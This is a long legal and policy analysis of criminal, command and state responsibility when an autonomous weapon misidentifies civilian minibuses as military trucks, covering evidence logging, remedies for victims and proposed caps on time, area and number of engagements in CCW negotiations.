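The third row probably describes most commanders who would leave the system running. A commander with a schedule to keep who has just seen the system make one mistake may hope it was a fluke. Bo thinks recklessness or negligence will most probably lead some people to fail to stop a system, because the systems are hard to understand and targeting moves fast.

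The Protocol requires a person to act "wilfully". Under the ICRC's commentary, this covers someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen, and excludes ordinary negligence. In the Galić case, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it was enough if the accused "should have been aware" of the victims' civilian status. Gaeta reads this as requiring intent for the act of attacking but only recklessness about who the targets were. "Should have been aware" sounds closer to negligence, which the tribunal has said is not enough, so a careful prosecutor would not rely on that phrase alone. A Bosnian court later followed the tribunal's approach in the case of Novak Đukić.

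Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. A person has knowledge of a consequence if she is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", and the appeal judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, took this to mean virtual certainty. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads the Katanga judgment as confirming that recklessness and *dolus eventualis* are not enough. Some scholars hope to avoid this result because they think the word "intentionally" in the definition of the crime of attacking civilians could have a wider meaning. Gaeta sees little room for that reading, because the court's Elements of Crimes, which guide its judges, require intent as to both the attack and its civilian object. But if she is right, it is hard to explain how the trial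 judges in Ntaganda could use this crime to punish indiscriminate attacks.

A broader reading of "intentionally" would not make it easier to hold the commander responsible for a disproportionate attack, because both treaties require her to *know* that the attack will cause excessive harm. The six deaths at 09.00 are not enough by themselves for her to know this about the engagement at 10.15. She could hardly claim to be uncertain if the observer had reported that the road was full of refugees in minibuses and that the system was treating every minibus as a truck. But she might reasonably think the mistake would not happen again if he had reported that the first minibus was painted army green and towing a field gun.

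Because near certainty is required, counting by activation can also hurt the commander. Suppose she activates a swarm for 200 engagements, knowing that it misidentifies civilian vehicles 2 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 98 per cent.

If each engagement counts as a separate attack, the commander is never more than 2 per cent sure that a given attack will hit civilians. If the whole activation counts as one attack, she is nearly certain at the start that it will hit some, and a prosecutor could call this virtual certainty. Judges would probably be reluctant to accept this argument, since any air force that plans a month of bombing is equally sure that some of its bombs will hit civilians by mistake. For the crime of disproportionate attack, the harm from about four mistakes would also have to be clearly excessive compared with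 the value of nearly 200 successful strikes.

Negligence is mostly a matter for national law. Some states punish certain war crimes committed negligently, and others deal with carelessness through military discipline. Even then, Bo and colleagues warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, may prevent users from noticing a risk. The weapon's manual can provide evidence of what a commander knew. If the legal review approved the system only for roads without civilian traffic and the manual repeats that limit, a commander who ignores it will find it harder to deny that she knew the danger.

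### Treating the machine as a subordinate

Superior responsibility punishes commanders for what they fail to do. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to report them for investigation. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise control properly. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I contains an earlier version of the rule, and Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent breaches and act against those responsible.

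Command responsibility is attractive here because its "should have known" standard lets a court convict a commander who was negligent about her subordinates' crimes. A charge of attacking civilians requires at least recklessness and, at the ICC, probably near certainty. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a somewhat stricter test for command responsibility, asking whether the commander had information that put her on notice. The observer's report at 09.10 would seem to meet either standard if the system counted as one of her forces.

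In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue that command responsibility can apply to the use of autonomous weapons. They write about software that chooses its own targets in computer networks, but most of the reasoning carries over to a drone. In their view, a commander's relationship with such a weapon "resembles and replicates" her relationship with a soldier. The weapon and the soldier both act independently within limits that the commander sets. She can give the weapon instructions, restrict its area, monitor it, correct it and withdraw it, which are many of the powers that show effective control over troops. They do not regard a weapon's unexpected action as disobedience, because the weapon is still processing her order, though not as she intended.

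The rest of their argument applies closely to the four engagements. If a weapon in the field has already mistaken something civilian for a military target, they think its commander should have known that it might do so again. In their view, she must then have the software corrected or, if that is not enough, deactivate the weapon. They even suggest that a commander who cannot reach a weapon inside an enemy network may have to warn the enemy. They would not convict a commander who examined the information and reached a reasonable but wrong conclusion.

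Superior responsibility also requires the subordinate to commit a crime, but a machine lacks the state of mind that a crime requires. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, explains that Buchan and Tsagourias address this problem by analogy with a soldier who kills while insane. The soldier may escape punishment, yet his superior may still be liable for failing to stop him. They therefore think it is enough that the machine performs the outward act of the crime, such as striking civilians.

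Spadaro rejects the idea that an autonomous weapon can be a commander's subordinate. She argues that control over a tool is different in kind from control over a person, and that being able to withdraw or replace a weapon does not make it a subordinate. She looks at the signs of effective control that the ICC's trial judges listed in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops committed crimes in the Central African Republic. They include the power to promote and discipline members of the force, and a shared ideology, both of which make sense only for people.

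She also points out that a superior must punish crimes or refer them to the authorities, which no commander can do with a machine. She does not accept the analogy with an insane soldier, because insanity is an exceptional excuse, whereas a machine can never form a criminal intent.

The argument about punishment is not decisive, because a commander might "repress" a machine's conduct by switching it off, as Buchan and Tsagourias read the word. But Spadaro is right that there is no underlying crime. If the outward act were enough, a commander would become a war criminal by being careless about a malfunction, although a soldier who is equally careless with a gun commits no crime under the treaties. States could create a crime of negligently supervising a weapon, and there may be good reasons to do so. Doing that openly would be better than having judges reach the same result by calling a drone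 a subordinate.

The theory is also weakest in the cases where people most want to apply it. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that effective control becomes doubtful when a weapon acts too fast for its commander to follow or operates out of contact. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, an October 2026 paper on AI cyber tools, raises the related objection that knowing a system's documented capabilities does not mean a commander "should have known" what it would do, since a system working at machine speed may give her no warning before the harm occurs. That fairly describes the first minibus, but it does not excuse the commander for the second, because by then she had an hour's warning.

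### Failing to supervise a human operator

Superior responsibility clearly applies when the subordinate is a person. Suppose a commander oversees an operator who sees the system attacking minibuses and lets it continue because he doesn't care who is inside. The operator may have committed a war crime. The commander is then responsible if she knew or should have known about the crime and failed to step in.

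The commander's responsibility depends on the operator's. Spadaro holds that the operator must have committed a crime in full, including its mental element. If he honestly thought that both minibuses were trucks, he committed no crime for which the commander could be responsible. The doubts about omissions and recklessness therefore apply to the operator's conduct too, and a case against the commander at the ICC could fail because the operator was merely reckless.

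The rule produces a strange result when the commander knows more than the operator. Suppose the observer reports only to her, and she says nothing while the operator carries on in good faith. She is much more to blame than he is, but because he has committed no crime, the prosecutor would have to charge her directly. The Rome Statute allows a court to convict someone who commits a crime through another person, even if that person is innocent, but the prosecutor would still have to prove her own intent and knowledge.

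Spadaro thinks the doctrine is still useful as a guide to what commanders must do before anything goes wrong. They should make sure that operators understand how the system works, how it can fail and how to switch it off, and they should obtain reports on its strikes. She accepts that there may be no criminal responsibility for a first malfunction. After it, both the commander and the operator are on notice, and the commander may have to suspend use of the system until someone has fixed it. Spadaro is writing about later uses of the weapon, but her reasoning applies equally to later engagements in the same activation, provided that somebody tells the commander what the first ones hit.

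A commander who takes over after the first minibus is in a similar position. International tribunals have refused to hold new commanders responsible for crimes that subordinates committed before the change of command, a rule Buchan and Tsagourias disagree with. But the rule would not protect her if the operator committed a crime at 10.15, because she was already in charge.

### The responsibility gap

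In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience will make mistakes neither their makers nor their users could foresee, so nobody can fairly be blamed for them. Writers on autonomous weapons call this the responsibility gap. Opinio Juris' *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) gives the legal version, that an autonomous process between the human decision and the harm makes it difficult to prove what the person foresaw and what she caused. Programmers are unlikely to be held responsible for war crimes instead, because a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict and they usually do their work in peacetime.

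Gaeta replies that the person who used the autonomous system still carried out the strike. She quotes an Italian criminal lawyer's phrase that such a system "does not act, but it is acted upon". The person who used it attacked the minibus, just as they would have done with a missile that went astray. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the machine, rather than a person, committed the crime. It doesn't remove the gap that worries most criminal lawyers, because a court cannot convict the attacker without proving their state of mind, as Gaeta acknowledges.

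Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, thinks the problem is overstated. Soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, often because of fear, anger or bias, and courts do not normally punish honest mistakes. If autonomous weapons made fewer errors than soldiers, he sees little reason to object that nobody goes to prison for those errors. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to his article, disputes the contrast between human and machine mistakes. It argues that a machine's error may result from a human one, because people design these systems, choose the target profiles and decide where to use them.

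Heller's comparison works well for the first minibus, because a careful gunner could have made the same mistake and the law would have excused him too. It works less well for the second. If a pilot fires at a minibus by mistake, learns what he has done, and an hour later fires at another without looking more carefully, the second shot is a new act, so a court can go straight to the question of what he knew. The commander of the autonomous system may have been just as indifferent, but she only had to leave it running, so her lawyer can argue that she did nothing that the law defines as a crime.

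Some of the gap predates autonomous weapons, since the ICC's reluctance to punish recklessness would also make the pilot harder to convict. Autonomy adds many people whose job is to watch a weapon and stop it, while criminal law was written mainly for people who fire one. A state could narrow the gap without a new treaty by making failure to stop a known malfunction an offence under its own military law. It could also require the system to pause after a reported mistake until the commander orders it to resume, so that the next attack would begin with her order.

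## State responsibility and the records needed to trace a strike

The commander who left her system running after it destroyed a minibus might escape conviction because a prosecutor could not prove her intent, or because she took no new action before the second strike. Neither defence would do much to protect her state from responsibility. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. A state is responsible for an act or omission that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. As Bo and colleagues explain, these rules do not themselves require fault or damage, though a particular obligation may.

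### Acts of the armed forces

Acts in war are usually easy to attribute to a state. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, cited in the commentary reproduced in the ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*, makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", including acts against orders.

State responsibility removes several obstacles that a prosecutor would face. If the commander goes home at 09.05 and her replacement ignores the observer's report, both are acting for the same state. If headquarters receives the report and never passes it on, the state has both the knowledge and the power to stop the system, even if no individual does. Failing to pass on the warning may itself be a failure to take feasible precautions.

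*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) argues that a strike by an autonomous weapon is still attributable to the state, because the commander's decision to use the weapon is the state's own conduct. Pacholska also suggests, as a proposal rather than existing law, that future systems able to rewrite their own rules could count as agents of the state. Her reason is fairness to a commander whose tested and approved weapon fails in the conditions it was tested for. The proposal would help with attribution, which is rarely the hard part, but a court would still have to decide whether the machine's mistake broke any legal rule.

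### Whether an honest mistake is a breach

Lawyers disagree about whether the state has broken the law if everyone involved was careful and the strike on the first minibus was an honest mistake.

The Protocol states that civilians "shall not be the object of attack" and uses the word "wilfully" only when it defines the grave breach. Some scholars conclude that the basic rule has no mental element and that the state therefore breached it at 09.00, whatever anyone believed. Others reply that directing an attack at civilians implies some intent, and that an honest and reasonable mistake rules out that intent.

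Pacholska finds modest support for the second view and concludes that it is defensible. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which settled claims from the two countries' war of 1998–2000, looked for an intention to target civilians in its 2005 *Partial Award* on the western and eastern fronts. In 2017 an English court described the principle of distinction as a ban on intentional attacks. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also interpret the rule as requiring intent.

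These authorities offer less support than they appear to. The commission was distinguishing unlawful shelling from ordinary war damage, and it mentioned indiscriminate attacks as well as deliberate ones. It did not rule on accurate fire at a misidentified target. The English case concerned licences for arms exports to Saudi Arabia.

Even on the second view, the mistake has to be reasonable. Pacholska imagines villagers carrying machetes who flee an attack at night towards a base guarded by an automated gun. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they also think the group is hostile, and he authorises fire. She sees no breach, and thinks it irrelevant whether the wrong information came from software or a sentry. In the other, the gun fires without confirmation. She finds a breach of both precautions and distinction, because nobody did everything feasible to verify the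 target. That conclusion depends on sentries being available to check. If the gun had been guarding an empty stretch of border, the argument would have to focus on the decision to use it with nobody there to confirm targets.

A machine has no beliefs, so its mistake cannot be honest or reasonable in the ordinary sense. A court can instead examine what people believed about the machine, for example that it would hardly ever mistake a minibus for a truck on this road. Like the commander, a state that knew the error rate from tests cannot say that errors surprised it, although it may still argue that the rate was acceptable.

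According to Bo and colleagues, the United States holds that unintended harm from an accident or equipment failure is not "as such" a violation, while Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts caused by malfunction. These positions may differ less than they appear to, since under the American wording a failure to take precautions could still be a violation, and the Swiss wording covers only unlawful acts.

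Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical failure as *force majeure*, an event beyond the state's control that excuses it, whereas a design flaw that reviewers overlooked may make the state responsible. The excuse does not cover a risk the state has assumed, so it is hard to apply to a known error rate and even harder to apply to the strike on the second minibus.

A claimant can often avoid a dispute over intent by relying on the state's duty to take precautions. In June 1998 two Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs around a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele. The claims commission held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, without finding that it had meant to hit the neighbourhood.

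### What the count of attacks changes

The number of breaches has little effect on compensation, which covers the injury they caused. A state owes as much for one breach that kills nine people as for nine breaches that kill one person each. When a breach began matters more, because it determines which deaths the state is responsible for.

| Way of counting | Decision under review | Information that matters | Likely result for the minibuses |
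|---|---|---|---|
| By activation | Activation at 08.00, then the failure to suspend | Tests and intelligence at 08.00; the observer's report from 09.10 | Responsible for the nine later deaths |
| By target, each attack starting when the system engages | Each engagement | What anyone knew or could feasibly have checked just before it | Responsible for the nine; for the first six only if a better check was feasible |
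| By target, all starting at activation (the ICRC's view) | Activation, plus later updates | What people could foresee at 08.00, and what they learned afterwards | Responsible for the nine, and for all fifteen if minibuses were foreseeable |

Under Kwik's proximity test, the second row would probably apply here, because the engagements were at least half an hour apart along a thirty-kilometre road.

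The two ways of counting attacks lead to more different results if no observer reports the first mistake. Someone who treats the whole activation as one attack would find that nothing became apparent after 08.00, so the claim depends on the launch. Someone who treats each engagement as a separate attack would ask why nobody verified the fourth target. The state might answer that no check was possible without a link, but it would then have to defend choosing a weapon without one. A claimant can plead both theories, and would be wise to add the duty of constant care, which does not depend on how attacks are counted.

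Failing to suspend an attack is also arguably a continuing breach, which the Commission's articles require a state to end. From 09.10 the other side could demand that the state switch off the system, and it could also claim compensation later.

The International Law Commission's commentary adds that several acts or omissions can together make up one wrongful act. This principle is relevant to autonomous weapons because the failure may consist of a gap in testing, a vague order and a delayed message, none of them serious alone. A claimant cannot use it to treat a series of lawful strikes as unlawful unless the rule in question applies to their combined effect.

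### Reconstructing a series of engagements

To apply any of these theories, an investigator needs to know what happened between 08.00 and 10.15. The most useful records would be these:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Activation order, with its limits on area, time and targets | What the commander expected, and whether the system stayed within her limits |
| Target profile and software version | Whether testers knew of the confusion with minibuses, and which other units had the same fault |
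| Sensor data and match score for each engagement | What the system detected, and how narrowly each minibus passed as a truck |
| Times and positions | Which engagements were close together, and how long anyone had to act |
| State of the link | Whether a stop command at 09.10 would have arrived |
| The operator's display and messages | What had become apparent, and to whom |
| Any decision to continue, extend or resume | Whether a person renewed the mission after the warning |

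The log should also include objects that the system rejected. Hitting a minibus after correctly ignoring forty others looks very different from hitting the first one it detected. Investigators would also need a preserved copy of the software, so that they could replay the sensor data through it and see whether it repeats the mistake. If the data link fails, the evidence of why a munition fired may be lost with the munition.

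Exact times matter when investigators review a strike. In April 1999 NATO bombed a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia as a passenger train was crossing, and a second bomb also hit the train. The committee that reviewed the strike for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor, quoted in Giugni (2024), studied the weapon's footage frame by frame. It saw the crosshairs stay fixed on the bridge and estimated that the crew had less than seven or eight seconds to react. NATO had publicly shown the video at several times its real speed, which made the crew's time to react look even shorter. The committee could not agree on whether releasing the second bomb was reckless, and it recommended no investigation.

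The records also need to include the dates of the data behind the target profile. On 28 February 2026 an American Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 175 people, most of them children. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), early reports attributed the strike to outdated maps and intelligence. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base but had been a separate school since at least 2016. This was not an autonomous engagement, and human error seems to have been the main cause, but an autonomous system using the same outdated data could repeat such an error at every site on its list. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* points out that commanders who rely on intelligence from others must still assess its reliability.

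Logs can also mislead. The Asser Institute suggests audit trails based on blockchain, which would reveal later tampering but not whether the entries were originally complete or true. No log records what the commander was thinking. Bo and colleagues expect that digital logs from autonomous systems may help investigators, but that opaque software will make it harder to explain why a system chose a target.

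### Duties to investigate and keep records

No treaty on armed conflict expressly requires a state to log each engagement by an autonomous weapon. But the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I require states to repress grave breaches and suppress all other violations, and Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to report breaches. A state can hardly meet these duties if it cannot find out what its weapons hit, so there is a good argument that they already imply some record-keeping. It is still unclear which data a state must keep, or for how long. The European Union's AI Act sets logging requirements for high-risk civilian systems but exempts military ones.

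Armed forces can investigate under their own procedures. After Minab, the Pentagon opened an inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, which Lawfare describes as a commander-directed investigation to find facts and recommend action. A general from outside the chain of command led the inquiry.

Bo and colleagues recommend that states explain how they investigate harmful incidents and identify technical features that would make responsibility hard to trace. States could usefully check a weapon's logging during the legal review, before anyone fields the weapon. An inquiry should also cover the whole activation, however many attacks it contained. Investigators who examined only the strike on the second minibus might never learn that the system had already hit another one.

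### What victims can obtain

The law of state responsibility mainly gives claims to states, not to the people harmed, and no international court can hear a claim unless the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. In a civil war, the government that would normally bring the victims' claim may be the one that carried out the strike.

Eritrea and Ethiopia's claims commission existed because both governments had agreed to it. In 2009, nine years after the fighting ended, it awarded about $174 million to Ethiopia and $161 million to Eritrea, plus some $2 million for individual Eritrean claimants, according to JURIST's *International arbitration commission splits Ethiopia-Eritrea border war damages* (2009). On balance, Eritrea owed about $10 million. The awards included compensation for the Mekele school bombing, MyJoyOnline reported, but the commission could only express confidence that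 the governments would spend the money on civilians injured in the war.

Human rights courts let victims sue in their own names. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Khatsiyeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), relatives of two men killed inside Russia by fire from Russian military helicopters won their case over both the deaths and the poor investigation afterwards. For strikes abroad, the Lieber Institute's *Litigating the Act of Aggression as Human Rights Claims* describes a broad view that a state owes duties to anyone its military activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Some governments reject that view, and courts have disagreed about how far human rights treaties apply during active fighting.

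Most victims who receive anything get an *ex gratia* payment, which the state makes without admitting that it owes the money. After the 2009 Kunduz air strike, Germany gave affected families $5,000 each, and its highest civil court later rejected relatives' claims for damages. Such payments can arrive quickly, and nobody has to prove a breach or count the attacks, but they are small and discretionary. Pacholska observes that states also pay *ex gratia* for obvious violations, so a payment does not show whether a strike was lawful.

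A claimant who wants more than this has to prove the case, which Nasu (2025) calls difficult even when violations are flagrant. The state that fired usually holds the evidence. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that in July members of Congress were still asking for the Minab findings. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months and that officials would not publish it before 3 November.

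Courts can partly compensate for a state's secrecy. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which concerned mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice allowed a claimant to rely more freely on inference when the other state controlled the place where the evidence lay. The same reasoning could apply to a state that refuses to hand over a weapon's logs. It is less clear that the reasoning should apply when the weapon never recorded the data, unless the state could reasonably have ensured that it did.

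The claims commission's 2004 *Partial Award* on the central front required clear and convincing evidence. Many Ethiopian witnesses described deaths from shelling, but the commission dismissed those claims because it could not determine that the gunners had either aimed at unlawful targets or fired indiscriminately. It also distrusted Eritrean military documents about Ethiopian artillery fire, partly because of their dating and numbering.

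The claim over the town of Zalambessa was more successful. Photographs showed many buildings with their front walls pushed in, which suggested bulldozers more than artillery. The commission could not determine who had destroyed each house, so it held Eritrea responsible for 75 per cent of the damage. If logs covered only some of a long series of autonomous strikes, a tribunal could make a similar estimate, provided the logged strikes were typical of the rest.

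## Proposed limits on time, area and number of engagements

Governments could limit what an autonomous weapon may do after a single activation, without having to decide how many attacks a series of strikes contains. The limits could cover how long the weapon operates, how far it travels, how many times it strikes and what it strikes. Governments could also require that civilians be absent, or that there be some means of stopping the weapon. Engineers can build several of these limits into the weapon, and investigators can check afterwards whether it stayed within them.

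Caps also make the dispute over how to count attacks less important. If a system may search one field for ten minutes and strike at most three vehicles, counting by activation or by proximity will usually give one attack. Counting by target may still give three, but the commander has a realistic chance of assessing all of them before she switches the system on.

### Time and area

A time limit reduces the risk that the commander's information is out of date. In the earlier minibus example, a two-hour limit would have stopped the system at 10.00, fifteen minutes before it hit the second minibus. That minibus would then have been in danger only if the commander had reactivated the system, knowing what it had done. A prosecutor could then rely on that new act instead of the commander's failure to intervene.

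Time limits do much less to address the speed of successive engagements. A swarm could hit vehicles in five villages within ninety seconds, well within any time limit long enough for a slower weapon to be usable. A personnel carrier could also be put to use as an ambulance only ten minutes after the weapon is activated.

An area limit keeps the system in places the commander has assessed. It works best together with a time limit. In a simple model, civilian vehicles that the system might mistake for targets appear at a steady rate of r per square kilometre per hour, so a system searching an area A for a time T will meet about r × A × T of them. If the commander cuts the search from 100 square kilometres for four hours to 25 square kilometres for one hour, she reduces the expected number to a sixteenth.

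The risk to civilians varies greatly from place to place. A small area around a market may be more dangerous than a large one in a desert, so a treaty that limited only the number of square kilometres would protect civilians poorly. People can also enter the area after activation, and harm may spread outside it, as when damage to two substations stops a town's water pumps. If the enemy interferes with satellite navigation, the system may not detect that it has crossed the boundary.

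### Number of engagements

In the earlier series of twenty engagements, a 2 per cent error rate gave a 33 per cent chance of at least one mistake. A cap of five reduces it to:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

But if the commander reactivates the system three times, she is back at twenty engagements and 33 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the pause, when somebody can look at what the system has hit. On a foggy day when the system misidentifies one target in five, a commander with a cap of five should expect about one mistake before the pause, instead of four over twenty engagements. In the minibus case, a cap of two would have stopped the system immediately after the first minibus. The pause achieves little if the system sends back no pictures and nobody else can see the targets.

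A cap on engagements must also specify whether it applies to each system, each swarm or the whole operation. The Harpy destroys itself in its only strike, so a limit of one engagement per system would not restrain a commander who launched thirty of them. A limit per swarm seems better, but it may be hard to tell which machines belong to the swarm. At EJIL: Talk!, Sari points out that the characterization governments adopted in September 2026 covers weapons and components "operating together". In a network, the sensor that finds a target and the munition that hits it may change from one strike to the next, so it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination makes up the system. A cap on the whole operation would avoid part of this problem, but it would not limit the combined number of engagements when two commanders send separate systems into the same town.

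The easiest way round any of these caps is to end one activation and start another straight away. A cap therefore also needs a rule requiring the commander to make a fresh assessment before renewing the mission.

### Targets, civilians and recall

Limiting the types of target helps when an object's legal status might change between activation and strike. For this reason, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. That limit would not have protected the minibuses, because the system misidentified them as army trucks.

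One proposed limit would confine autonomous weapons to areas with no civilians or civilian objects. A misidentification there could not hit a civilian bus, and the commander would have almost no civilian harm to weigh, however she grouped the strikes. This is probably the most protective limit and the most restrictive, since it would rule out most fighting in and around towns. Somebody would still have to know that the area has no civilians and notice if refugees arrive. The limit would not protect enemy soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, or friendly forces such as the aircrew killed by Patriot batteries in 2003.

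Recall is the only one of these measures that lets people respond to a problem they did not foresee. It requires a working communications link, someone who learns of the problem, and more than a few seconds to act. A self-destruct timer needs no link, but it leaves the weapon active until the timer expires, even if an observer has already reported that the weapon killed civilians.

### What the UN drafts contain

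All of these ideas except the complete exclusion of civilians appear in some form in the rolling text of the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 included these terms:

| Subject | Terms of the December 2025 draft | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with the law | When people must exercise it, and how often |
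| Scale | Limits on "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" | Any maximum, and what happens on renewal |
| Changes during the mission | The system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters "without human intervention" | Which changes are significant |
| Stopping the system | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization | Whether people must be able to intervene |
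| Place and targets | "A defined perimeter" and only "military objects" | Whether civilians may be inside the perimeter |
| Accountability | Responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines"; states must have ways to investigate incidents | Which records a state must keep |

Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall would meet this condition if it destroyed itself at the end of its mission, even if it had struck the wrong vehicles in several successive engagements. The draft introduces the limits on scale with "should", which makes them recommendations, but it uses "must" for some of the duties on accountability. It also uses the word "attack" without defining it.

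Governments kept changing the text after December. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a new rolling text of 5 June 2026, draft reports of 7 July and 3 September, and a final report. The December terms are therefore a guide to the limits under discussion, but it would be a mistake to quote them as wording that every government accepted.

According to the ICRC's working paper, the July draft kept detailed measures on human judgement and control, and required systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also kept the ban on using systems whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. But the paper says the July draft dropped the December draft's restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, which the ICRC wanted restored.

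In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September, the chair said he had removed another paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. According to Austria, that paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. The chair had also cut a later paragraph to its essence so that it would not interfere in "internal matters". This was probably the paragraph on investigating incidents, so shortening it would be a loss for anyone trying to trace a series of strikes. Switzerland called the revised text the minimum basis for going further.

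The group adopted its report the next day. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair summarized the report for the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, covering the characterization of the weapons, existing law, human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. He did not mention a definition of an attack.

Governments also disagree about what the provisions on human control require. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey said the provisions set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood one clause to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised earlier. If that reading is right, a week-long search could satisfy the clause as long as a person had set its limits at the start.

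### The ICRC's treaty and the Pentagon's directive

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation. It would also confine these weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects, and require human supervision and timely deactivation or, where necessary, self-destruction.

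The limits are meant to keep the number of possible strikes small enough for a commander to judge them all before activating the weapon, as the ICRC requires. The proposed ban on targeting people is based partly on other concerns. In its August paper, the ICRC warned that police forces might use such weapons in ways that human rights law prohibits, and that armed groups or criminals might obtain them.

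The United States has relied on internal policy. CNAS dates the Pentagon's first formal guidance on autonomy in weapons to 2012. The current standard comes from the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which Sari still cited in 2026. The directive requires designers to give a weapon's commander and operator the means to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the mission, and the directive does not require a new human judgement before each engagement.

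The directive requires a system to complete its engagements within a period and a geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The Pentagon therefore already accepts that an autonomous weapon needs limits. Under the directive, however, the commander's intentions set those limits, whereas the ICRC wants the law to restrict which limits the commander may choose. A commander who intends the system to search a populated valley for a week has given it a time limit and an area, but the ICRC's proposed treaty would forbid the mission.

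The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. A review may stop a bad design, but reviewers cannot know whether a particular road will be full of refugees when a commander uses the weapon. Because the directive is department policy, the Pentagon can change it without the approval of Congress or foreign governments.

### Lost links and mass attacks

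The first military argument against fixed caps is that if the enemy jams the link, operators cannot authorize a system that has reached its limit to continue, and the force may lose a weapon that was about to find its target. The second is that an enemy who knew that every American drone stopped searching after two hours could hide its launchers for two hours and then bring them out.

This objection is strong against a duty to keep a weapon recallable at all times, and against a rule that a person must renew the mission mid-battle. It is much weaker against the other caps, because a clock, a stored boundary and a counter on board the weapon all work without a communications link. The case for these caps is strongest when the link is down, because nobody can correct the weapon then.

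Mass attacks are a better argument against a cap on the number of engagements. If thirty missiles are approaching a ship and its gun may make only twenty engagements, nobody would have time to make a sensible decision to renew the activation after the twentieth. The crew could die because of a rule meant to protect civilians, even though no civilians are nearby. The enemy could also send cheap decoys first to use up the allowance.

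A rule could set different limits for different situations. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open water is already limited by target and place, so a low cap on engagements would increase the risk to the crew and add very little protection for anyone else. But a gun defending a base in a town needs more care because of falling debris. The Pentagon's directive makes a similar distinction, exempting some supervised defences against sudden or mass attacks from its senior review.

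The case is harder when a force wants to send hundreds of munitions against an armoured advance through farmland and villages. Any cap low enough to make the commander's forecast reliable may also make the attack fail, and supporters of caps have to admit this. Their opponents have to explain how the commander could lawfully make the same attack without caps, since existing law already forbids attacks whose effects she cannot limit as required. If she can explain what the swarm will hit and why the civilian harm will not be excessive, she has probably set most of the limits herself.

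Russia objected more broadly at the preparatory meeting, saying that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. It wants states to choose their own methods of human control. A precise autonomous munition could be safer than artillery, and a cap would do harm if it led a commander to shell a village instead. This is a reason to let the cap depend on the surroundings and the available alternatives, but it does not justify leaving a week-long search uncapped.

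The ICRC can reply that armed forces already use most of these weapons with caution similar to what its caps would require. Governments would find it easier to write those habits into law now than to restore them after several armies had abandoned them. The history of anti-personnel mines supports early action but also casts doubt on caps, because governments first tried restrictions and precautions, and most later decided that only a ban would work.

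Neither the ICRC's proposals nor the December draft sets a number of hours, square kilometres or strikes, so the case against fixed caps does not fully apply to them. Leaving the numbers to the commander has the opposite weakness, because she could set limits as loose as a week and 200 engagements. The best compromise is probably to require the commander to set limits before activation that are no wider than her forecast can support, and to record them. An investigator could then ask what she knew that justified each limit, and whether she reassessed the situation before extending it.

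### The November 2026 mandate

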